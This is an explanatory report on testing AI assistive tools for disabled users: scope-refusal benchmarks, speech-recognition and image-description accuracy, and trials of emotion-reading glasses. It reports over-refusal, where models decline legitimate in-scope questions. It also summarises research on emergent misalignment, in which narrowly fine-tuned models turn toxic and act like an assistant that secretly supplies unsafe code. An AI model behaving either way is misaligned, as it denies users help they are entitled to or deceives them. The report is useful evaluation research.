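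In the main English comparison by Lei and colleagues, 12 models failed to refuse an average of about 30% of plain out-of-scope questions and about 74% of those disguised as relevant. The paper also reports an average failure rate of 12.24% for plain questions, but its detailed results show that this covers only three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The 70.72% it gives as a failure rate for disguised questions is actually the number of percentage points by which the same three models' refusal rate fell.

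The paper scores each model by the harmonic mean of two quantities, 2AR/(A + R). A is the percentage of in-scope questions the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions. The score is low whenever either quantity is low. A model that answered everything would have an A of 100% and an R of 0%, and would score 0%.

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of plain out-of-scope questions and 28.70% of disguised ones, so R was 64.01%. Its score was therefore

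2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77%.

This score is a poor guide to choosing a model for an assistive tool. Qwen-3 235B hardly ever answered a plain off-topic question, and few users of a photo describer have reason to disguise one. Mistral 24B scored higher, at 79.96%, but it refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer, which would be the more serious fault for someone who depends on the tool.

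Lei and colleagues also tested six closed models, which companies offer only through their own services.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9% |
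| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1% |

Instructions alone kept the three flagship models on topic for at least 95% of plain questions, compared with 42% for Mistral-7B in the IBM test. The two studies used different requests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide probably reflects real progress. The cheaper models were much less consistent. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the in-scope questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every plain off-topic one. Among the open models, Llama-3.1 8B refused only 25% of plain out-of-scope questions, while an equally small Qwen model refused 99%. A maker who switches to a cheaper model could therefore change the tool's scope without changing its instructions.

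These models have since been replaced, and published results for their successors come from tests of a slightly different ability. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) measures how AI agents in a workplace handle suspicious requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.991 out of 1 for safety, and Gemini 4 scored 0.982. They scored lower for completing tasks, at 0.842, 0.884 and 0.942 respectively. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents go ahead with an action when they should and hold back when they should not. The models it covers held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Neither benchmark tests whether a model keeps to a topic, but if newer models show the same pattern in assistive tools, users will get unnecessary refusals much more often than answers outside the tool's purpose.

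### Attempts to make instructions work better

The wording of the instructions makes a large difference. Lei and colleagues divided each role's instructions into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain out-of-scope questions with only the first part and 71% with all eight. Its acceptance of in-scope questions fell by only about three percentage points.

Adding a reminder after each question, telling the model to go back to its instructions and decide whether to respond, raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54% to 95%. The same reminder made Gemma-3 27B refuse 63% of questions within its scope, up from 26%. Mistral 24B handled the reminder well in English, but in Hindi the reminder cut its acceptance of in-scope questions from 67% to 19%. A developer that tested the reminder only in English could release a tool that refuses most in-scope questions from Hindi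 speakers.

Fine-tuning worked much worse for Lei and colleagues than it had for Yunis and colleagues. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 example questions from ten roles to strengthen their refusal of out-of-scope questions, but Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate for plain out-of-scope questions fell from 60% to 3%. One possible reason is that Yunis and colleagues trained each model for one fixed set of tasks, whereas Lei and colleagues' models had to learn a general skill of comparing a question with whichever role they had. Makers of assistive tools are closer to Yunis and colleagues' situation, since their tool's job stays the same.

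Restrictions can also weaken during a conversation. In the role of a human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions at first, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question. Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate for plain questions did not drop in this way. For tools that allow follow-up questions, a test that starts a new conversation for each question would miss this problem.

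### When an off-topic answer matters

None of the 21 roles in OffTopicEval was an assistive tool for disabled people. The closest were CareCompanion, which helps patients prepare for appointments and organise their medicines; MindEase, which offers mindfulness exercises; and LinguaBuddy, which gives language learners conversation practice. CareCompanion's reminders could help someone with a memory impairment, but the test did not involve disabled users, photographs or speech.

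Most of the failures it counted would also do little harm to a disabled user. If a blind person asks a photo describer which planet is largest and gets the right answer, the tool has gone beyond its purpose, but the person has learned something. A refusal would send them to another app, which may be slower or less accessible. The businesses Lei and colleagues have in mind have other reasons to object, such as legal liability for what a chatbot tells a customer.

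Lei and colleagues argue that a model that answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one, has lost control of its boundaries and may fail to observe more important ones. Their results only partly support this. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 8% of plain off-topic questions but 78% of disguised ones, so its answer to an astronomy question was a poor predictor of how it would respond to manipulation. It may have answered the plain questions simply because they were harmless.

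However, some out-of-scope answers are dangerous. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a tool that should only answer questions about how to set up a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis or to choose a treatment, answering could break regulations or professional rules even if the advice is correct. A vulnerable user may also act on advice the tool is not fit to give, such as the dieting tips given by Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot.

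Dangerous requests to an assistive tool are usually close to its ordinary work. The maker of a photo describer has more reason to worry about dosages, rashes and whether it is safe to cross a road than about law exams. A model that refuses 99% of exam questions might still read out most dosages, because exam questions are easy to recognise as off topic, while a photograph of a pill bottle looks like any other request to read a label. A more useful test would use requests just inside and just outside the tool's purpose, and give more weight to errors that could injure someone.

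### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves in others. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

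The effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. One reading is that the models learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Later research supports this reading. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews studies that reproduced the effect with other training data, including bad medical advice, and in models that reason step by step before answering. Some identified features inside the models that correspond to a persona and help cause the change. Another found that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than bad behaviour confined to one subject. Harmless data can also have unexpected effects. For example, training on outdated bird names changed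 the identity a model seemed to adopt.

These results may not apply to real products. Minder and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, argue that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for a model's full training, and they recommend mixing in ordinary data. A careful maker who did this might avoid much of the problem, but a small company might fine-tune a general model only on a few thousand examples of its own, which would be closer to the experiments.

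For an assistive tool, the effect would matter most if the maker had trained it on flawed examples and users could talk to it freely. A conversation-practice app for autistic people is a fairly good example. If its training examples included manipulative or contemptuous social advice, the model might become hostile when a user mentioned something else, such as being lonely. Such a change would have far fewer chances to show in a captioning tool that only transcribes speech. A maker that relies on instructions alone does not itself cause the effect, because it does not alter the model.

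A maker who tests the tool only on its own job could miss the change. The app might give good feedback on every practice conversation, leaving the maker no reason to suspect that its other behavior was different. Good scope restrictions would make the change even harder to notice, because the model would decline the questions that could reveal it. To look for it, the maker would have to remove the restrictions temporarily, ask the model the same general questions before and after fine-tuning, and compare the answers.

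## Accuracy tests of image description, captioning and speech recognition

A tool can keep strictly to its purpose and still do its job badly, so accuracy tests measure how often it gives a wrong answer. Testers collect a fixed set of inputs, such as photographs or recordings, and people write down the right answer to each. The testers then run a system on the inputs and score how closely its output matches those answers. This works best when people agree on the right answer. They usually agree about the words someone spoke, but they agree less about the emotion on someone's face.

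### Word error rate

The usual score for captions and speech recognition is word error rate (WER). With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N spoken words, it is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a pharmacist tells a deaf customer, "Do not take the white tablets before Friday's blood test." That is ten words.

| Caption | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Do take the white tablets before Friday's blood test | 1 deletion | 10% |
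| Do not take the white tablets before Monday's blood test | 1 substitution | 10% |
| Don't take white tablet before the Friday blood tests | 4 substitutions, 2 deletions, 1 insertion | 70% |

The first caption tells the customer to take tablets they should avoid, and the second gives the wrong day. The third has by far the worst score but is the only harmless one. Changing a dose from "two" to "ten" would also count as a single error.

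*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", with a word error rate (WER) of 20%, and another produced "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40%. A reader would understand the second transcript despite its higher WER.

The organisers added a meaning score to capture this difference. It combines three automatic measures: whether the transcript logically implies what the speaker said (weighted 0.40), how similar the two are in meaning (0.28), and how similar they sound (0.32). The weights come from six people's ratings of how well they could understand the speaker from each transcript. The first transcript above scored 42% and the second 90%. Across 29 systems, the meaning score and WER had a correlation of −0.96, so they ranked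 the systems in nearly the same order. WER is therefore a reasonable way to choose between systems, but it doesn't show which mistakes could hurt someone.

The score also depends on what the testers count as the right transcript. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may repeat words or abandon a phrase and start again. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, asked six people with aphasia how they would want a transcript to handle this. All six preferred the version without fillers, fragments and repetitions because it best reflected what they meant to say. This choice can change which system scores better. OpenAI's Whisper was more accurate than Amazon's service when the researchers kept nearly everything in the reference transcript, but less accurate when they removed the repetitions.

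### Photographs taken by blind people

VizWiz is a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The questions came from a phone app, begun in 2011, in which users took a picture, spoke a question and received an answer, often from a person online. Over four years, 11,045 users asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) made a test from about 31,000 questions whose askers had agreed to share them. Ten online workers answered each question from the picture, providing the test's reference answers.

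Earlier tests of this kind mostly used clear pictures from the web and questions that people wrote for the test. Blind photographers, however, can't check whether a picture is blurred or too dark, whether a finger covers the lens, or whether the object is in the frame. Blur removes the detail that distinguishes printed letters, and a badly framed picture may leave out the side of a packet with the date on it. One user asked what type of pills were in a picture that was too poor to tell. Another asked for an expiry date that the picture did not show.

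The workers judged about 28% of the questions impossible to answer from the picture. A model that always answered would therefore be wrong at least 28% of the time, even if it recognized everything in the pictures, while one that always declined would be right about 28% of the time despite being useless. As with the refusal tests for scope, a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model answers too often or declines too often.

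VizWiz also leaves out many of the pictures where an error would do the most harm. To protect the privacy of the people who took them, Gurari and colleagues removed pictures showing prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail. This was a sound decision, but a high score on VizWiz is therefore little evidence of how well a system reads prescription labels. The questions are also old, and people who waited minutes for a stranger's answer may have asked different things from people who now get a description in seconds.

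Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which He and colleagues asked GPT-4o, the general model that Be My AI adopted that year, for directions over short distances. Some questions could not be answered safely from the available evidence, and the correct response was to recognise this. The model often gave wrong directions. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but any test of a navigation aid should include questions like these. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which blind participants used ChatGPT's live video chat. It was more reliable in still scenes than in moving ones, and it misjudged where objects were.

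None of these results shows how often a current photo describer would give someone the wrong dose. A test to measure this would use medicine labels photographed by blind people, including some where blur or the curve of the bottle hides the dose. It would count errors in the drug's name, dose and frequency separately from other errors. By the 3/n rule, a tool would need to read 3,000 such labels without a wrong dose before its maker could be 95% confident that it gets the dose wrong less than about 0.1% of the time.

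### Dysarthric speech

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles of speech. It can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. Speech recognisers now get fewer than 5% of words wrong for typical speakers, according to earlier research cited in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025). For people with dysarthria, the error rate ranges from about the same level to more than 50%.

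Part of the reason is a shortage of recordings to train on. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects speech from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a history of stroke. In its 2025 challenge, developers trained systems on recordings from some participants. The organisers then ranked the systems on recordings of 50 other people saying sentences that were not in the training data. The baseline, an unmodified Whisper large-v2, had a word error rate of 17.82%. The best team reached 8.11% by fine-tuning Parakeet, a speech recogniser from Nvidia. Whisper and Parakeet are both essentially single-function models.

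Zheng and colleagues also tested the next version of Whisper, large-v3, without fine-tuning. Its WER was 22.81%, higher than its predecessor's, so an app upgraded to large-v3 would have become less accurate for these speakers.

The winning figure probably makes the technology look more accurate than it is. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the test speech, and speech therapists' intelligibility ratings of the project's recordings cluster heavily at the mildest level, according to *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026). Results also varied widely between people. Among speakers with Parkinson's disease, the winning system's average WER was 9.61% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a few people must have had far worse results than the rest.

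The project's second challenge, in 2026, used a more varied group. Of the 193 people in its two hidden test sets, only 13 had Parkinson's disease, while 58 had cerebral palsy and 32 had Down syndrome. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* that their entry, a fine-tuned version of Parakeet, reached a WER of 11.69% on the first hidden test, against 21.53% for the official baseline. Another model scored 14.03% on the same test, according to *CANDOR* (2026). These rates are higher than the best result of 2025, but because the speakers differed, they don't show that recognition has got worse.

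Nguyen and colleagues also grouped 124 speakers by how many errors unmodified Whisper made on their speech. They then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning, using the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. The table covers only sentences that were new to the model.

| Whisper's character error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet before fine-tuning | Parakeet after fine-tuning | Errors removed |
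|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning helped most where the need was greatest, but nearly a third of the characters were still wrong for the last group. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use the system at these error rates. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) concludes that word error rate (WER) alone cannot show whether people can use a system.

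Many tests overstate systems' accuracy by reusing sentences from the training data. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on new speakers, its character error rate was 2.58% on sentences from the training data and 6.42% on new ones. The familiar sentences were not simply easier, because before fine-tuning the model did worse on them than on the new ones. Differences in length explained part of the gap, but a gap remained between recordings of similar length.

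The same effect could help some users. When a person repeated a sentence they had recorded for training, the error rate was only 0.75%. Someone who gives the same 50 commands to a smart home might benefit from recording them first. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, partly because both recordings came from the same session. Live versions of their system ran on ordinary computer processors with a delay of less than a second and a character error rate of about 8%. This suggests a tool could transcribe impaired speech without sending recordings to a company's servers.

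These figures do not cover deaf people's speech, since deafness is not among the project's five conditions. They are also of little use for judging accuracy on stuttered speech, because Zheng and colleagues give no separate error rate for the seven speakers in the 2025 data who stuttered at great length. A maker could not use the challenge results to claim that a recogniser works for deaf people or people who stutter.

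### Speech recognisers and general models on the same recordings

Alsayegh and Masood tested four dedicated speech recognisers and four general models that accept audio on the same recordings of 732 phrases and sentences from eight dysarthric speakers with cerebral palsy or ALS. They ran all the tests on two days in September 2025, and none of the systems had extra training or instructions. The table gives the word error rates.

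| System | Type | Mild dysarthria | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | Recogniser | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Recogniser | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | Recogniser | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | Recogniser | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | General model | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | General model | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
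| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General model | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o did best on mild dysarthria, the best systems of each type were level on moderate dysarthria, and two of the recognisers did best on severe dysarthria. GPT-4o's lead on mild dysarthria is less than one percentage point and is based on two speakers, so it may not mean much. The gap on severe dysarthria is larger but is based on only four speakers, whose results also varied widely. Averaged across the systems, the word error rate was 49% for one speaker and 78% for another.

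Much of GPT-4o's deficit on severely dysarthric speech arose because the model sometimes wrote its transcript in a language other than English. When Alsayegh and Masood told it to transcribe the English speech word for word, its error rate fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, the same as Whisper's. A two-sentence instruction worked about as well as a longer one explaining that the speech was dysarthric and might be slurred or slow, so the improvement seems to have come from the restriction rather than the information about the speaker. The Gemini models, which had less of the language problem, did not benefit consistently from instructions and sometimes did worse with them.

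*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested whether two general models could use clinical details about a speaker to work out unclear words. It gave each model either correct or deliberately wrong details. Voxtral-Small performed equally well with both. Gemma-4-E2B gained slightly from correct details in two of the conditions. Broad knowledge seems to help little here unless the model can connect it to the sounds.

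Deepgram's medical recogniser, which is narrower than its standard one, did slightly worse on mild and moderate dysarthria and about the same on severe dysarthria. Alsayegh and Masood suggest that its extra training covered medical terms but not unusual speech, though they did not test this. A disabled buyer therefore learns little from a label such as "medical" about whether the product will recognise their voice.

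The comparison left out phrases of one or two words, such as "yes" or "stop", which people often use to control devices. It also left out recognisers fine-tuned on dysarthric speech, which are the strongest single-function systems for this job. In the 2025 challenge, one team combined the two types of system by fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 and then correcting its transcripts with a large language model, reaching a WER of 10.90%. Another team fine-tuned the same version of Whisper without the correction step and reached 10.03%. The teams' training methods differed in other ways, so these results do not show that the language model increased errors, but it gave no obvious advantage.

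The 2018 VizWiz tests on photographs could not compare dedicated systems with today's general models, which did not yet exist. Medicine labels would be a useful test for that comparison. When a label is blurred, a dedicated text reader may return garbled text, while a general model may guess a likely dose. The general model could therefore be more dangerous even if its error rate is lower.

### Speech recognition and aphasia

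Aphasia affects language, so a person may pronounce words clearly but struggle to find them or form sentences. It often makes writing and typing difficult too, so people with aphasia have a reason to use speech recognition but find its mistakes harder to correct.

Mei and colleagues compared six commercial speech recognition services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it. All six had higher word error rates for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI did best, with error rates of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for the others. Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. The gap remained when the researchers matched the two groups for age, gender, education, race and background noise. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, and the companies have probably updated their services since.

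Error rates depended more on the type of aphasia than on the choice of service. Average error rates ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, in which people speak fluently but have trouble finding words, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe type. Whisper was the third most accurate service for anomic aphasia and the least accurate for global aphasia. A buyer who relied on an overall ranking could easily choose the wrong service for a particular person.

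### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper also sometimes adds phrases or whole sentences that nobody said, which barely affects these error rates. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through it in April and May 2023. It made such additions in 187 of them, or 1.4%. When one speaker described calling the fire brigade to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". In another transcript, it added that someone with a viral illness took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

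The researchers found these cases by transcribing each recording twice. Invented text usually differed between the two runs, while text based on real speech stayed much the same. They then checked the suspicious transcripts by hand. The method misses inventions that appear identically both times, so the 1.4% figure is probably too low. They judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful because these contained violence, false claims about people or their health, or false signs of authority such as made-up web addresses.

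Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. When Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups for age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. Pauses are a likely cause. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the others, and Whisper invented text more often in recordings with longer silences.

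Even if only 1.7% of short recordings are transcribed with invented text, the risk adds up over a conversation. The recordings of people with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds, so 100 of them would take about 26 minutes. If each transcript had an independent 1.7% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.983¹⁰⁰, or 82%.

WER hardly reflects these inventions, because one invented sentence in 70 recordings barely changes an average over thousands of words. The 2025 challenge also capped WER at 100% for each recording, so a long invention could count no more than a transcript with every word wrong. Deepgram's two recognisers returned nothing for 14 recordings of severely dysarthric speech. Alsayegh and Masood scored each blank transcript as 100% wrong, even though a reader can spot a blank more easily than a fluent invention.

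Whisper hallucinates even though it can only transcribe and translate speech, so a narrow task doesn't prevent hallucination. Koenecke and colleagues suspect the cause is how it generates text, which may resemble the methods behind OpenAI's chatbots. They ran the 187 recordings on which Whisper had failed through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable hallucinations. Choosing those recordings made the comparison unfair to Whisper, but Mei and colleagues, who checked a wider set of transcripts from the same six companies, also found hallucinations only in Whisper's. They confirmed 56, of which 53 involved people with aphasia.

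Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, shortly after an update, and only 12 still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 came from people with aphasia. The researchers also reran a random sample of 250 recordings and found one new case of invented text, so the update had not moved the problem to many other recordings.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. Because the system records when each word begins and ends, its developers could remove the repetitions by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds, which is too short to be real speech.

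Speech recognition systems still make errors on recordings without speech, such as traffic noise, for which the correct transcript is empty. WER is undefined for these recordings because it divides by the number of spoken words, so testers count how often the system writes anything. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the sounds in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The invented text was typically subtitle phrases, fillers and markers for applause.

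Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found a rate of 86.88% for the same model on a different set of sounds. They also found that Whisper's internal representation of a sound contains signs that the model is about to invent text. By adjusting this representation as the model ran, they cut the rate to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Even the lower rate could produce a lot of false text for a deaf person who leaves captions running in a quiet room. An app could avoid much of it by checking for a voice before transcribing.

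### From error rates to undetected errors

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the text that Whisper invents during speech. That may be true of a hearing reviewer who has the recording, but a deaf person reading live captions has only the text. The same error rate therefore poses a different risk to each of them.

If e is a tool's error rate and c is the share of errors that the user catches, the rate of undetected errors is

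e × (1 − c).

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a study.

| Error rate | Share the user catches | Undetected errors | Per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 40 |
| 0.625% | 20% | 0.5% | 5 |

The first two users have the same tool, but the second misses eight times as many errors. For the second user to be as safe as the first, the tool would have to make one-eighth as many errors, as in the last row. A maker that tests its product with sighted or hearing staff may therefore badly underestimate the risk to its customers.

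A tool's error rate can fall without reducing this risk in proportion. Suppose 4% of a tool's answers are absurd, so users always catch them, and another 1% are wrong but plausible, so users never do. A new version that removes every absurd answer would cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. Its maker could truthfully advertise an 80% reduction, but the rate of undetected errors would still be 1%. Users might also become less careful, because they would no longer see the tool make obvious mistakes.

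Declining to answer can reduce the risk much more. Among 1,000 questions like those in VizWiz, about 280 have no answer in the picture. If the tool guesses at all 280 and the user catches 20% of the wrong guesses, 224 go unnoticed. If the tool instead declines 90% of these questions, it guesses at only 28, and about 22 wrong guesses go unnoticed. If this caution also makes the tool wrongly decline 5% of the 720 answerable questions, the user has to take another 36 photographs but misses about 200 fewer errors. The extra photographs are worthwhile for medicine labels, though perhaps not for the colour of a shirt.

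Accuracy tests measure how often a system makes errors but not how often users notice them, because the tests compare the system's output with a reference answer that users never have. Measuring how often users notice errors requires disabled people to use the tool on tasks where the researchers know the right answer. The result will vary with the person, the task and how plausible the errors are.

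## Controlled trials of social-communication and cognitive aids

Accuracy tests compare a tool's output with a right answer. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to use the tool or go without it, then measure whether the users' skills or daily lives change more. The results of the two can differ. Glasses that name facial expressions correctly would fail a trial if the children wearing them got no better at dealing with people, and a pair that often made mistakes could succeed if it led families to spend more time playing together.

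Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate a tool's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, since children mature and can score higher when they retake a test. The lack of a comparison group seems to have mattered for Superpower Glass, smart glasses meant to teach autistic children about facial expressions. In *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, 14 families tried the glasses at home with no comparison group. The children got better at a test of naming emotions, and 12 of the families noticed more eye contact. A later randomised trial used the same test and found no significant difference between children with and without the glasses.

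### Superpower Glass

The single-function system ran on Google Glass, a glasses frame with a camera and a small display. The camera sent video to a phone, where software looked for a face and classified its expression as neutral or as one of seven emotions. When the software found a face, the border of the display turned green, and the system then identified the emotion with an emoji or a voice. Its developers explain in IEEE Spectrum's *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions* that children were meant to use it for six weeks and then stop, so the aim was to teach a skill.

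Voss, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism*, enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving applied behaviour analysis, a common behavioural therapy. They assigned 40 to use the glasses as well and 31 to continue with therapy alone. Families in the first group were to hold four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks. The trial had four main measures.

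| Measure | How it works | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vineland scale, socialisation part | Interview with a parent or carer | 4.58 points in favour of the glasses (P = 0.005) |
| Social Responsiveness Scale | Questionnaire for a carer | Not significant |
| NEPSY-II, social perception part | Child identifies emotions in photographs | Not significant |
| Emotion Guessing Game | Child names 40 expressions that an actor performs live | Not significant |

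Using four measures makes a false positive more likely. If the glasses had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Voss and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the Vineland result still passed. They describe the gain as comparable with that from standard therapy. The P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 7.8 points, so the true benefit could be small.

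The bigger doubt is that the Vineland score depends on reports from parents, who knew which group their child was in. The clinicians who recorded the outcomes did not know, according to *Occhiali ad alta tecnologia per il miglioramento della socializzazione nei bambini* (Bertoldi, Brutti and colleagues, 2020), an Italian appraisal of the trial. Rebecca Jones, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine, suggests in The Transmitter's *Tech firm’s ‘Superpower Glass’ for autism not so super, experts say* that seeing their child wear the glasses may have changed how parents perceived the child's behaviour. Parents' expectations had less influence on the two tests in which the child had to recognise an emotion, and neither showed a significant benefit.

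Many families also dropped out. In the first six weeks, 13 of the 40 children with glasses (33%) left, compared with 6 of the 31 others (19%). Another 16 left before the end of follow-up, for a total of 35 of 71. Bertoldi and colleagues attribute most of these losses to difficulty with the device. Families assigned to use the glasses used them about 12 times on average, half as often as the researchers had asked.

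Six weeks after treatment ended, the improvement on the Vineland scale had disappeared. By then the remaining children in the comparison group had also been offered the glasses, so the trial could not compare the two groups over this longer period. The appraisal mentions difficulty with the device but no injuries. It also cites a study of Empowered Brain, a similar system for Google Glass, in which 16 of 18 users managed to wear and use the device and reported no negative effects.

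The US Food and Drug Administration gave Superpower Glass "breakthrough" status in February 2019, which speeds up review but is not approval. Cognoa, a company founded by one of the trial's authors, held an exclusive licence to sell it. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, told The Transmitter that the study used science as "a marketing exercise".

In 2020 the developers were rebuilding the software with newer methods. They were confident that it worked but wrote that "we don't really know why". The emotion labels might help, the green border might draw attention to faces, or the games might give families a reason to interact. A trial in which some children wore glasses that showed only the green border could have separated these explanations. It would also have helped control for parents' expectations, because every child would have worn the same device.

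### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, dispute the assumption behind tools like Superpower Glass that a face shows what someone feels. They reviewed more than 1,000 findings and concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Adults in urban cultures scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, according to Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling*.

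Glasses that detected every scowl would still miss the 70% of a parent's angry moments in which she doesn't scowl. They would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they concentrate or face a bright light. If a parent is angry in 10 of 100 moments, she scowls in 3 of them. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 90 moments, that adds 4.5 scowls, so she is angry during only 3 of the 7.5 scowls, or 40%. The 10% and 5% are invented for illustration, but the calculation shows how software could classify every expression correctly and still be wrong most of the times it told a child that a parent was angry.

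*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* supports Barrett and colleagues. It examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable expressions. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario. Superpower Glass also labelled anger, sadness, disgust and contempt, and its software had no information about what was happening in the room.

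In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and reported what the expressions meant to them. Analysis with a neural network identified 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, and 63% of that meaning was shared across the countries. This suggests that faces carry more information than a strict reading of Barrett and colleagues implies. However, people can agree on what an expression means even if it doesn't reveal how the person making it feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, partly because they rely on posed faces. Both emotion tests in the Superpower Glass trial used set pictures or acted expressions, so a better score would not have proved that a child could read a parent's real feelings.

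The developers' account of the glasses gives a partial answer. They accepted that the software would make mistakes and designed the display accordingly. To reduce errors, the software stored each person's neutral face and looked for differences from it, so that a grandfather with a naturally furrowed brow would not always appear angry. This helps with differences between people but not between situations. Parents could also watch recordings of interactions with the child and discuss them, which could help with situations, although the software only finds the clip and the parent has to explain it.

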